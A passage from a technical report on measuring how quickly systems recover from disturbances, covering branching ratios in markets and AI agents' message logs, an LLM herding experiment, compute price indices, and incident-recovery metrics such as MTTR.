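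Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, used a statistical criterion to choose how flexible the background should be, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that the markets they studied were critical. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, found that once they controlled for outside variation, n hardly depended on window length and was usually far from 1. Sornette is an author of most of the papers that reject criticality, including the replies to criticism of his own 2012 result, so the independent Japanese finding carries extra weight. The evidence suggests that much of the apparent criticality came from changing outside conditions.

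*Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026), however, reports near-critical estimates for electricity trading in both normal and stressed periods, with n only 0.0025 higher under stress. Whatever the true value of n in that market, an indicator that changes so little between calm and stress would be a poor warning.

### A background that explains too much

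A flexible background can also hide real self-excitation. In the extreme case, where an analyst sets the background equal to the observed rate, every burst counts as outside demand and n comes out near zero, as Filimonov and Sornette point out. A detrending window that is too short causes the same problem by absorbing slow returns to normal.

When Sornette let both the background and n vary freely in simulations and smoothed them, the result depended on the amount of smoothing. With some settings, real bursts of self-excitation were counted as background, while others gave estimates of n above 1 when the true value had never exceeded 1.

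His remedy is to compare two models with the same number of adjustable parameters, one allowing a temporary change in n and the other a temporary change in the background, and to choose between them with a criterion that penalises complexity. In simulations, a surge of purely outside events then led to a false report of n above 1 less than 1% of the time, with a modest increase in missed detections. The analyst still needs a good estimate of how long after-effects last, since a wrong value can make an outside surge look like self-excitation.

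Assuming a constant n is also risky, because a single value can hide a short runaway phase. Sornette simulated records in which n was 0.65 except during one period, of length 8/β, when it was 1.35. Fitting a single n to these records typically gave 0.96, which matched neither phase nor the time average of 0.79.

*Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) treats the criticality question as unsettled and suggests reporting a more modest quantity, the number of events that one event triggers within a short time. In data on eight US stocks, the total n changed by a factor of up to 1.7 depending on how finely the background rate could vary, and the usual criteria favored different versions. The number of price changes that one change triggered within a second hardly moved. Slow triggering looks like slow changes in demand, but a reply within a second is hard to mistake for a change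 in demand over half an hour. The same count would work for quick automatic replies between agents, but it would miss messages an agent sends after an hour's work.

### Counting replies in agents' logs

Unlike market data, agents' logs can record which event caused which, if each message carries the identifier of the message it answers. The operator can then calculate n directly by dividing the number of triggered messages by the number of messages that could have triggered them. Messages with no recorded parent make up the outside demand, so the operator doesn't have to estimate a background rate.

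The estimate of n becomes more precise with more messages. If each message triggers others independently, the standard error is roughly √(n/N), where N is the number of parent messages. With n = 0.9 and 1,000 messages, the standard error is 0.03. When 1/β is one second, one standard error either way gives a relaxation time of about 8 to 14 seconds. With 100,000 messages, or 17 minutes of traffic at 100 a second, the standard error falls to 0.003 and the range narrows to 9.7 to 10.3 seconds. Inferring parents from timing alone keeps only about half of this information, according to Sornette's simulations.

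The operator should count replies per message, not the share of messages that are replies. The two are equal in a steady state, but a share can never exceed 100%, so it can't show when messages trigger more than one reply each on average. In Sornette's simulated records with a runaway phase, about 92% of events were triggered, the same share as in a stable channel with n = 0.92.

Grouping replies by the time of the message that caused them also dates a change more accurately. Sornette applied this method to the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea. Transmission from the hospital cases had collapsed by 28 May, before the number of new cases peaked. The usual reproduction number, which groups infections by when the newly infected fall ill, dropped below one about two weeks later. Part of that lead exists only in hindsight, because it takes time to see how many people a patient has infected. In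 real time, the method would have confirmed the collapse a few days sooner. The newest messages on an agent channel have likewise not yet received all their replies, so the count must allow for replies still to come.

An agent may read 20 messages before it writes one. If the log credits each of the 20 with a full reply, n comes out up to 20 times too high, so each should get a twentieth of the credit. Even when the log records a parent for a message, the agent might have sent that message anyway, for example because it posts its prices every hour. Where this matters, an operator can withhold a random sample of messages and measure how many fewer replies follow.

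Some logs also contain clusters that never happened. In Lee's data, about half of the recorded changes in the best available quotes were artefacts of combining several exchanges' feeds, which turned one price move into two records less than a millisecond apart. The estimated amount of triggering within a second was about three times as high in the raw data as in the cleaned data. A gateway that logs a message both on arrival and on delivery would have the same effect.

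Batching can also inflate the estimate of n. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events, about seven a second, that arrived in one-second bundles. When they spread each bundle over a single millisecond, as an analyst who trusted the timestamps might, they estimated n at 0.86.

### When the log covers only some of the messages

In an ecosystem with many owners, no operator sees every message. Suppose an operator's log contains a random 30% of the messages on a channel where n is 0.9. Each logged message still triggers 0.9 others on average, but only 30% of those appear in the log, so counting them gives an estimate of 0.27 for n. With 1/β = 1 second, the channel would seem to recover in 1.4 seconds when it takes ten. Replies to unlogged messages would also look like outside demand.

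Neuroscientists and epidemiologists have the same problem, since they record only a few neurons out of millions or a fraction of infections. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) reviews the solutions. The classical estimate compares activity at one step with activity at the next, and it is biased when part of the system is unobserved. Random sampling does not change how long activity stays correlated with its own past, and the review describes a "multistep" estimator that uses this fact.

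Suppose complete counts have a correlation of 0.90 with the counts one second earlier and 0.33 with those 11 seconds earlier, which fits a relaxation time of ten seconds. If sampling halves both correlations, they become 0.45 and 0.17. Estimating the relaxation time from the 0.45 alone gives about 1.3 seconds. But the ratio of the two correlations, which measures the decay over the ten seconds between them, is still 0.37, so it still gives an estimate of ten seconds.

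This works only if the sample is random. A company that logs only its own agents has a complete record of that group and no record of any others, and its agents may answer each other far more or far less often than they answer outside agents. Changes in outside demand also produce lasting correlation, even if the log is complete.

### Long tasks stretch the after-effect

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* reports a fit to trading data from the Chicago exchange operator CME with n ≈ 0.80 and an after-effect of about 167 microseconds, so a burst fades with a relaxation time of 0.8 milliseconds. If agents with the same n take ten minutes on average to finish a task and send the resulting messages, the relaxation time is 50 minutes.

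Recovery therefore slows when tasks get longer, even if no agent triggers more messages. If ten-minute tasks become twenty-minute tasks, the relaxation time doubles to 100 minutes. An operator who tracks only n would miss this, but plotting the delay between a message and its replies on the same graph would show it. The slowing is load-driven if the delay grew because servers are busy, but it is a structural loss of recovery if agents took on longer work at the same load and capacity.

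Long reply delays also cause the short-window problem that Hardiman and colleagues found. Suppose agents have n = 0.9 and reply after two hours on average, and a log covers 30 minutes. The log contains only about 12% of the replies to its messages, so n appears to be 0.10. If better models cut the average delay to ten minutes, the log contains 68% of the replies, and n appears to jump to 0.61. Agents would seem to have started triggering each other's messages, even though n was still 0.9 and the relaxation time had fallen from 20 hours to 100 minutes. The operator can avoid this error by keeping a log that covers many times the average reply delay, or by dividing the count by the share of replies that had time to arrive.

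### Do agents' cascades correct themselves?

The branching ratio counts how many messages follow from a message, regardless of their content. Hashemi and colleagues studied content instead, in a herding experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents decided without knowing what others had chosen, which gave a baseline for each song's appeal. Another 16 groups of 720 agents per model saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and half of these groups saw the list sorted by that number.

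The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations departed from the baseline and how much groups of the same model differed from one another. They compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs under similar conditions. The models departed from their baseline about nine times as far as people had when the counts were visible but the list was in random order, and about four times as far when the list was sorted. With the sorted list, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its baseline appeal did, for all 13 models.

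To test for self-correction, they split each group's recommendations into an early and a late half and checked whether the late half agreed better with the baseline ranking. It did in 15 of 16 groups of people. Among the models, agreement rose in some groups and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when the list was sorted, so their cascades generally did not correct themselves.

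Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and with the sorted list, GPT-5 departed from its baseline about as far as people did. Less herding did not reliably lead to self-correction, but Hashemi and colleagues say correction might still occur in a longer sequence. The comparison with people is loose because Music Lab participants listened to and downloaded real songs, while the agents read lyrics. Each group was made up of copies of one model, and the agents could not talk to each other.

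The experiment gives no value for n because the number of agents was fixed and each acted once. A recommendation could not bring in another agent and could only influence agents that had not yet acted. In a channel like this, the number of messages could stay steady while agents crowd onto the same few choices, and an operator would notice only by tracking those choices.

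## What compute prices show

When agents crowd onto the same computing power, the compute price can rise, then fall back as demand eases. These changes could be used to measure recovery only if the price follows demand from minute to minute, and most compute prices do not.

### How providers set the price

Large customers mostly rent graphics processors (GPUs) under private contracts. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, describes a fragmented market in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), with buyers and sellers setting prices mainly in undisclosed one-to-one deals. The price of a one-year contract usually stays fixed for the year, even if demand changes.

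Providers also post list prices, per GPU-hour for chips and per million tokens for models, and change them when they choose. *The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted model prices from 86 providers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, in steps that came when new and better models went on sale. Half of the total decline came in two months. A sudden drop in this kind of price usually reflects a product launch.

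Providers also sell the same model at different speeds. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Quanyan Zhu, 2026) found that in a large marketplace for model access on 31 October 2026, the median price was half the standard price for work that can wait and double for priority service. These ratios stay the same whether the chips are idle or full. When capacity runs short, providers ration it with queues and rate limits, which cap how much each customer may use. The consultancy BCG describes the same practice for flat subscriptions. Agents' requests are then refused or delayed, so scarcity shows up in error rates and latency before it affects any price.

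Only spot prices and marketplace offers could change quickly enough to keep up with agents. Cloud companies began selling idle machines at variable "spot" prices in 2009, but Amazon later replaced bidding with prices that change more gradually. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, GPU owners can change their asking prices at any time. Quanyan Zhu proposes that model providers reset a spot price every 15 minutes. An agent sending one request a second would still send 900 requests between resets.

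His pricing rule would also weaken the signal. It sets the spot price halfway between the standard price and the cost of capacity, including its scarcity value, so the spot price rises by only half as much as that cost. If the standard price is $10 per million tokens, the spot price is about $5 when spare capacity costs almost nothing and $7 when it costs $4. When models share chips, a surge in demand for one raises the spot prices of all of them.

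### A small market near its limit

Suppose five groups of owners offer 1,000 GPUs. Buyers take the cheapest first, and everyone pays the price of the last GPU rented.

| GPUs offered | Asking price per hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | $2.00 | 600 |
| 250 | $2.50 | 850 |
| 100 | $3.50 | 950 |
| 40 | $6.00 | 990 |
| 10 | $12.00 | 1,000 |

If buyers want 800 GPUs, the price is $2.50, and a 5% increase in demand doesn't change it. If they want 945, the price is $3.50, and a 5% increase in demand raises it to $12. The price therefore mostly reflects how little spare capacity is left.

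Sellers can move the price too. If the owners of the 250 GPUs ask for $3.25 instead of $2.50, the price at a demand of 800 rises by 30%, even though demand hasn't changed. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that GPU prices largely follow the pricing decisions of Nvidia, which has more than 80% of the market. Scarcity also matters. The same paper reports that the purchase price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage.

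Product launches also seem to raise prices. In spring 2026, the rent for Nvidia's newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, according to an index published by the firm Ornn. The investor Tunguz notes that the jumps happened around the same time as launches of major models. Launches are frequent enough that some would coincide with price jumps by chance, but a burst of new demand is still a more plausible explanation than a loss of recovery.

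Supply is close to fixed during an incident but grows over a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026, or about 8% a month and 0.3% a day. At this pace, the 1,000 GPUs in the example become about 1,600 in six months. If every group of owners adds capacity at the same rate, the price at a demand of 945 is then $2.00 instead of $3.50.

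Growth can also be uneven. Epoch AI reports that the computing power shipped in Broadcom's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year, faster than raw computing power. Each unit of computing power therefore supports nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before, so its rent could rise by more than 75% without making that work more expensive.

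### Does a slow return after a spike mean slow recovery?

Price levels are a poor measure of recovery, so the time a price takes to fall back after a spike might be more informative. Electricity has the longest record of such spikes. Like GPU time, it is hard to store, so a shortage raises its price immediately. On 5 February 2001, the Nordic spot price rose from about 200 kroner per megawatt-hour to a record 1,951.76 within three hours, according to *Entropy of the Nordic electricity market*.

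Electricity spikes usually fade much faster than ordinary price movements. *Estimating fast mean-reverting jumps in electricity market models* (2018) explains that a model with a single recovery rate makes spikes look too persistent and ordinary movements too brief. *A survey of electricity spot and futures price models* (2021) likewise warns that how a price recovers from a spike does not represent how it behaves in calmer conditions.

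Price spikes can mislead anyone looking for critical slowing down. Suppose ordinary price movements have a relaxation time of 24 hours, spikes have one of 2 hours, and spikes contribute a quarter of the variance. The autocorrelation between hourly prices is then 0.87, which implies a single relaxation time of about 7 hours. If the market starts running out of spare capacity and spikes come to contribute three quarters of the variance, the autocorrelation falls to 0.69 and the implied relaxation time to less than 3 hours. The market would appear to recover faster, the opposite of the expected warning, even though neither kind of movement has changed speed.

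Spare capacity is one of the main confounds. *Modeling the stylized facts of wholesale system marginal price (SMP)* (2014), a study of the Greek electricity market, cites earlier findings that price spikes are more likely when reserve margins (spare generating capacity) are low and when temperatures are far from average. Spikes also cluster, and in the Nordic market they occur mostly in winter, so a second spike can easily look like a slow recovery from the first.

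Fuel costs cause a different error because they change the level the price returns to. If more expensive gas raises the normal price from 50 to 60 while a spike is fading, an analyst who still measures from 50 will wrongly conclude that the price never recovers. A chip launch or a new list price could shift the normal level of GPU rents in the same way.

Even without these complications, the length of a price spike depends on headroom. In the earlier market of 1,000 GPUs, suppose a surge adds 40 GPUs to demand, then fades exponentially. The price jumps from $3.50 to $6 and drops back once total demand is at or below 950.

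| Ordinary demand | Relaxation time of the surge | Time the price stays at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| 930 | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 940 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 945 | 10 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 930 | 20 minutes | 14 minutes |

The second and fourth rows have identical price records, although ordinary demand has grown by about 1% in one and the surge takes twice as long to fade in the other. Someone who knew how many GPUs were in use could tell the two cases apart by comparing price spikes at equal demand, as with a server's recovery times, but most price records don't include that number.

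Unlike electricity demand, much computing work can wait. Quanyan Zhu's rule therefore prices spot work by the cheapest capacity available before its deadline. A ten-minute shortage would barely move such a price if cheaper capacity became available an hour later. But when buyers postpone jobs on their own, a price spike can last longer, because the jobs return as soon as the price drops and push it up again. This can happen even when every system involved is working normally.

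### What the 2026 price records can show

Publishers now track GPU rental prices closely, but they design their indices to give a stable reference price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indices for three Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis rejects implausible jumps, carries a provider's last price forward when a reading is missing, and blends in survey results gradually.

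These steps make sense for a benchmark, but they distort measurements of recovery. Rejecting jumps can delete the spike, and carrying prices forward makes successive readings more alike. If a provider's hourly prices were pure noise and a fifth of the readings were missing, the filled-in series would have an autocorrelation of 0.2 instead of zero. Heavier smoothing distorts the series more. A seven-day moving average of daily noise has an autocorrelation of 0.86, which looks like a relaxation time of six and a half days.

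Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, tested the effect of missing data on a daily index of Vast.ai asking prices. When a random 20% of quotes were missing, the index was 2.8 times as volatile as the complete index and moved in a different direction on 35% of days. Using the median of the previous seven days' index values reduced the volatility to 0.82 times that of the complete index, but the direction was then wrong on 60% of days.

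A price index can also miss a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, sold out. Over the same period, SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 went from $2.84 to $2.80. One likely reason is that a sold-out offer has no price to record. *ShuntServe* (2026) found that high-end GPUs were also often unavailable on the spot market in one of Amazon's US regions in mid-March. The number of GPUs available would have been a better indicator of scarcity than the price.

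The choice of price also matters. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In November, paid use of AI models rose by 79% and GPU rents went up, but the average price of model use fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). An operator tracking compute prices that month would have seen a rise or a fall depending on which of these two prices they used. The average price of model use is weighted by volume, so it can also fall because customers move to cheaper models.

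Futures, which are contracts on a later price, would add little for this purpose, because a spike that doubles the rent for ten minutes raises the monthly average by 0.02%. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the planned start of trading, with each contract covering 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the CFTC had extended its review to 9 November. Smalera's *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (2026) reported that the exchange Kalshi has offered weekly and monthly contracts on GPU rents since July.

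The CME contracts would follow daily indices from the data firm Silicon Data, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* refreshes posted rents from more than 35 providers every five minutes, which is unusually often for a public source. The table shows how much of a disturbance with a ten-minute relaxation time would remain at the next reading.

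| Price record | What it covers | New reading | Disturbance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUTable | Posted GPU rents | Every 5 minutes | 61% |
| SemiAnalysis | Composite of GPU rents | Every hour | 0.2% |
| Silicon Data | On-demand GPU rents at smaller cloud companies | Every day | Practically none |
| Louis Zhu | List prices of models | Every month | Practically none |

Hourly and daily records could still reveal a shortage that takes weeks to clear, but not a service that takes 20 minutes to recover instead of 10. GPUTable checks prices every five minutes, which is often enough in principle, but a provider may leave its prices unchanged for months.

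No study appears to test compute prices as a sign of slowing recovery. Wong examines how reliably an index measures the price level, and Quanyan Zhu simulates how much a provider could earn. A fair test would need transaction prices at intervals of a minute or so, the number of free GPUs at each moment, and many disturbances with known starting times, so that researchers could compare price spikes at equal headroom. With the number of free GPUs, they could measure how quickly that number recovers and might not need prices.

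## Measuring recovery after routine incidents

Something small goes wrong or changes in a running service almost every day, and an operator who can see inside the service can time each return to normal instead of inferring recovery from prices. This is the most direct measurement of recovery because it needs no theory linking recovery to ordinary fluctuations. Deployments (releases of new software), restarts and failovers (when a standby machine takes over from another) happen often enough to compare one month with the next, whereas major outages are too rare and too varied.

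### The procedure

1. Decide in advance which disturbances count, and include every one that fits the rule.
2. For each disturbance, record when its cause ended, how far the metric then was from normal, the first-attempt load and the capacity.
3. Subtract the path the metric would have taken without the disturbance.
4. Measure how quickly the remaining deviation shrinks.
5. Compare only disturbances with similar utilisation, capacity and size.

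The rule for choosing which disturbances to measure can refer to their cause but never to the recovery. "Every deployment to the search service and every supplier fault shorter than five minutes" is a good rule. "Every incident that the team noticed" is a bad one because the team is more likely to notice disturbances that take longer to fade. If half of all disturbances fade in 2 minutes and half in 10, an alarm that detects only those longer than 5 minutes gives an average of 10. Replacing it with an alarm that detects all of them lowers the average to 6, although the service recovers exactly as before.

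Mixing incidents with different causes creates a similar problem. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, tracked a general recovery time for years, then narrowed the measure in 2023 to recovery from failed deployments. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the old definition did not separate failures caused by a software change from those with an outside cause, such as a data centre outage.

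The clock for the second step starts when the cause has gone, and that moment differs between kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | The clock starts when | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | the last server runs the new version | how many servers changed at once |
| Failover | the standby takes requests | how long nothing answered |
| Restart | the restarted server takes requests | whether its caches were empty |
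| Rate-limit change | the new limit takes effect | the old and new limits |
| Brief supplier fault | the supplier answers normally | the length of the fault |

A rate-limit change may move a metric's normal level. If it does, the operator should measure the metric's return towards the new level.

Skipping the third step can make recovery look several times slower than it is. Suppose a failover happens at 8:00, when latency is normally 200 milliseconds and rises by 2 milliseconds a minute as the working day begins. The failover adds 100 milliseconds, which fade with a relaxation time of 10 minutes. By 8:20, normal latency has risen to 240 milliseconds and about 13.5 milliseconds of the failover's effect remain, so measured latency is 253.5. An operator who still uses 200 as the baseline sees a deviation of 53.5 and calculates a relaxation time of 32 minutes. The expected path can be estimated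 from the same hour in earlier weeks or from server groups that the disturbance did not affect.

In the fourth step, the method depends on the shape of the return. If the return is exponential, the logarithm of the deviation falls in a straight line over time with slope −λ, and the relaxation time is the time to half-recovery divided by 0.69. A quick check is to compare how long the deviation takes to halve with how long it then takes to fall to a quarter. The two halvings take equal time in an exponential return, while a backlog that drains at a constant pace completes the second in half the time. A second halving that takes longer than the first suggests an additional, slower process, such as caches refilling. If the return is not exponential, time to half-recovery is the better measure, provided the disturbances are of similar size.

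The fit should stop once the deviation is hard to tell from ordinary scatter, say at three times the scatter's typical size. A disturbance ten times as large as the scatter stays above that threshold for only 1.2 relaxation times, so a single small incident gives only a rough estimate and the method depends on having many.

### A backlog of 60,000 jobs

A service can complete 1,000 jobs a second, and a brief supplier fault has left 60,000 jobs waiting. The backlog shrinks at a rate equal to the service's spare capacity, which is 1,000 jobs a second minus the rate at which new jobs arrive.

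| | Load (jobs per second) | Headroom | Time to clear the backlog | Drain rate divided by headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, at night | 500 | 500 | 120 s | 1 |
| March, at midday | 900 | 100 | 600 s | 1 |
| September, at midday | 900 | 100 | 1,200 s | 0.5 |

The March figures show load-driven slowing. Recovery takes five times as long at midday because load has used up four fifths of the headroom, and it speeds up again at night. In September the load and the nominal capacity are the same as at midday in March, but the service recovers at half the speed. If both figures are correct, that is a structural loss of recovery.

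Only 50 jobs a second are missing, so a first-attempt load of 950 instead of 900 would explain the whole difference, as would a true capacity of 950 instead of 1,000. No server is idle while a backlog exists, so the number of jobs completed per second during the drain equals the true capacity. If the servers complete 950, capacity has fallen, and restoring it should restore the old drain speed. If they complete 1,000 and 50 of those are retries, the service is generating the extra load itself.

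The same 50 retries a second would lengthen the night-time drain only from 120 seconds to 133. A fault like this one is therefore harder to detect from incidents in quiet hours, although their drain times are less sensitive to errors in measured load.

Dividing the drain rate by the headroom makes backlogs of different sizes comparable. A backlog of 6,000 jobs clears ten times faster than one of 60,000, so an operator comparing only clearing times could mistake a run of small incidents for an improvement in recovery. When a metric returns to baseline exponentially, size has less effect on the time to full recovery. A deviation of 2 percentage points takes 3 relaxation times to shrink to 0.1, and a deviation of 20 takes 5.3. The time to half-recovery is the same for both.

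### Mean time to repair and its critics

Many companies already measure recovery with mean time to repair, or MTTR (the R can also stand for recovery or resolution), which is the average length of incidents in a month or quarter. The metric has a poor reputation among reliability engineers, largely because of the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič, who used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* to argue that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions and spotting trends.

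The experiment splits real incidents at random into two groups, shortens those in one group and checks whether that group's average duration comes out lower. The slides for *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) give the sizes of Davidovič's three company records as 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports the same experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. About a third of the time, MTTR appeared to get worse even though the incidents in one group had been shortened. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a version with a 10% reduction. Results were much more consistent for one company with thousands of incidents, but even there the comparison was sometimes wrong.

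Mean time to recovery can vary widely even when nothing has changed, because many incidents are short and a few very long ones dominate the average. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) simulated incidents from a single unchanging distribution of this kind, with a mean of 15 minutes, and averaged 25 incidents for each month. In the first year, the monthly average started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12, fell for five months and rose sharply at the end, all by chance.

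Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analysed 591 Cloudflare incidents from 2025. The longest was a minor compatibility problem that lasted about 18 days, while the longest critical one, the November outage, lasted about 7 hours and 40 minutes. Nash also found practically no correlation between an incident's length and its severity.

Long incidents still deserve attention because customers are more likely to run into a long outage than a short one (Brooker, 2026, *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*). If half of all outages last less than 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts more than 10 hours, MTTR is just over an hour, but Brooker puts the average that customers experience at around six hours. Under his assumptions, that is the full length of the outage, and a customer who arrives during it has about three hours left to wait on average. Removing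 the longest incidents to steady the average would therefore discard the ones customers are most likely to encounter.

MTTR is still in use despite the criticism. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes to mitigation, the point at which engineers have contained the harm. In its podcast, Google (2026) interviewed practitioners at a reliability conference who were dismayed that a keynote had brought MTTR back. de Vesine and Luck, in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, agree that MTTR produces spurious insights, but add that engineers can't just tell a business to stop measuring and have to offer alternatives. GitLab's page also lists an alternative that avoids much of the problem, the share of serious incidents mitigated within 30 minutes, because an 18-day incident counts the same in that share as a 31-minute one.

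How far the criticism applies to timing recovery after routine disturbances depends on the spread of the measurements and the size of the change the operator is looking for. The table gives the approximate number of incidents needed in each period for a change to exceed three standard errors. The middle column assumes that routine recovery times at matched load typically differ from their median by a factor of about 1.6. The last column uses the spread in Brooker's example, a factor of about 3.6. Both columns compare averages of the logarithms of recovery times, which long incidents distort less than they distort MTTR.

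| Change in recovery time | Routine disturbances | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10 | 60 |
| Grows by 20% | 135 | 900 |
| Shrinks by 10% | 400 | 2,700 |

The critics are right about outages, since few companies have 2,700 of them in a quarter. But a service with three deployments a week collects ten routine disturbances in less than a month, enough to notice that recovery now takes twice as long. These numbers assume that recovery times follow a log-normal distribution, and an operator should calculate the spread from the service's own record before relying on them. Brooker doubts that a log-normal distribution describes real recovery times well and recommends methods that assume no particular distribution. Comparing medians or ranks would work.

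### Repair time, open incidents and overlaps

Most incident records also mix the work of engineers with the behaviour of the system. Surfing Complexity notes that an incident can last 20 minutes or four hours depending on whether someone with the right knowledge is available. An incident might take 4 minutes to notice, 30 minutes to repair and 10 minutes for the backlog to clear, or 44 minutes in all. If repair later takes 10 minutes and the backlog takes 20, the total falls to 34 minutes, which looks like an improvement even though the service recovers half as fast.

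Official closing times are also unreliable. Nash describes a company whose quarterly figure looked terrible because an update to some logs had taken 116 hours. According to the 2025 analysis of Cloudflare's incidents, the time a status page marks an incident as resolved may have little to do with when customers stopped having trouble, which also differs between customers. If staff watch for a relapse for an hour before closing an incident, recoveries of 5 and 10 minutes are recorded as 65 and 70. Operators should take the start and end times from the metric itself and use status pages only to learn that an incident happened.

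Some incidents are still open when data collection ends. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) showed an incident that had been open for 14 minutes and was still under investigation. An analyst who collected the record at that moment would know only that the incident lasted longer than 14 minutes. If three incidents ended after 5, 8 and 12 minutes and two others are still open after 14 and 20, the median duration of the finished incidents is 8 minutes. Including the open ones raises the median to 12, whatever their final length, because both have already lasted longer than that. If an open incident is about equally likely to end in any minute, one can estimate the average duration by dividing the total time observed by the number of incidents that ended. That gives 59/3, or about 20 minutes, compared with about 8 for the finished incidents alone.

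A new disturbance can arrive before the last one has faded. If two shocks of equal size arrive 5 minutes apart and the relaxation time is 5 minutes, the deviation takes 10 minutes from the first shock to fall to half its original size, compared with 3.5 minutes after a single shock. Discarding every overlapping pair removes mostly slow recoveries. With a deployment every 30 minutes, for example, a 10-minute recovery never overlaps with the next deployment, while a 40-minute one always does. It is better to treat the first recovery as an open incident that the second shock cut short, or to fit both shocks together with a single recovery rate.

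Finally, a large shock can push a service into a metastable failure, as in the simulated retry storm. An exponential fit to such an incident is meaningless. The operator should list these cases separately, with the intervention that ended each one, such as throttling. Averaging them with the other incidents would hide the more important finding that the service could not recover on its own from a disturbance of that size at that load.

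### Testing recovery on purpose

When natural disturbances are too few or too uneven, an operator can create small ones of a known size. In the backlog example, removing a fifth of the servers for one minute at a load of 900 jobs a second leaves the service 100 jobs a second short. The backlog reaches 6,000 jobs and should clear within a minute of the servers' return. If 50 retries a second add to the load, the backlog reaches 9,000 and takes three minutes to clear. The fault is easier to see in this test than with a ready-made backlog, because the retries enlarge the backlog as well as slowing the drain.

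A test at a load of 500 jobs a second would create no backlog to recover from, since the remaining capacity of 800 is enough. The operator would have to remove more than half the servers to create one. Tests are therefore most informative when the service is busy, which is also when they are most dangerous.

A test pause that is too long can cause the failure it was meant to warn about. The server from the retry storm receives 9.5 requests a second and usually holds about 19. Pausing it for 2 seconds adds another 19 and does no harm, but pausing it for 10 seconds adds 95, enough for retries to keep the queue full. A cautious operator starts with the smallest pause that produces a measurable deviation, lengthens it in small steps, and has throttling ready before the first test.

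A model can rule out some dangerous settings before any load testing, which means sending a system heavy traffic on purpose. According to Alvaro and colleagues, a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run. At a large cloud company, their models of three or fewer servers reproduced many metastable failures within a few hours, work that would otherwise have taken weeks. Because the models leave out much detail, they are better for choosing tests than for replacing them.

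Testing one server group at a time limits the damage further. Ecologists have proposed testing landscapes the same way, by clearing a small patch, since nobody can disturb an entire forest. In their models, such patches recover more slowly as the whole landscape approaches collapse. But neighbouring plants help a patch regrow, and neighbouring server groups likewise take over requests from the one under test. A local test can therefore miss a weakness that appears only when every group is in trouble at once, such as dependence on the same database.

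In an ecosystem with many owners, a test also affects agents whose owners never agreed to it. These agents may retry, pay for a substitute service or abandon a task. If some switch suppliers permanently, load settles at a lower level after the test and the service appears to recover faster than it did.

### Does slow recovery mean that collapse is near?

Timing recoveries is worthwhile mainly if a slower return means the system is closer to a threshold. Experiments on living populations have tested this where researchers knew the location of the threshold. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew baker's yeast in sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside their walls and so feed one another, so a dense population grows well and a very sparse one dies out. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every population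 into fresh sugar solution. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 was transferred. They repeated this at eight dilution factors with many starting densities and found that populations could sustain themselves up to a factor of about 1,600 and always collapsed beyond it.

Near the threshold, the yeast recovered more slowly. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week, mostly at dilution factors above 1,200. The return time, which in theory should equal this correlation time, also clearly increased. The researchers estimated it by fitting an exponential to populations settling back to their normal density.

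The researchers also gave populations a one-day salt shock at dilution factors between 250 and 825. Those at the lower factors recovered and those at the higher ones died out. The shock was fatal by 825, but the population's variability began to increase substantially only around 1,000, and its correlation time later still. As with the retry storm, normal recovery from small disturbances did not rule out collapse after a large one.

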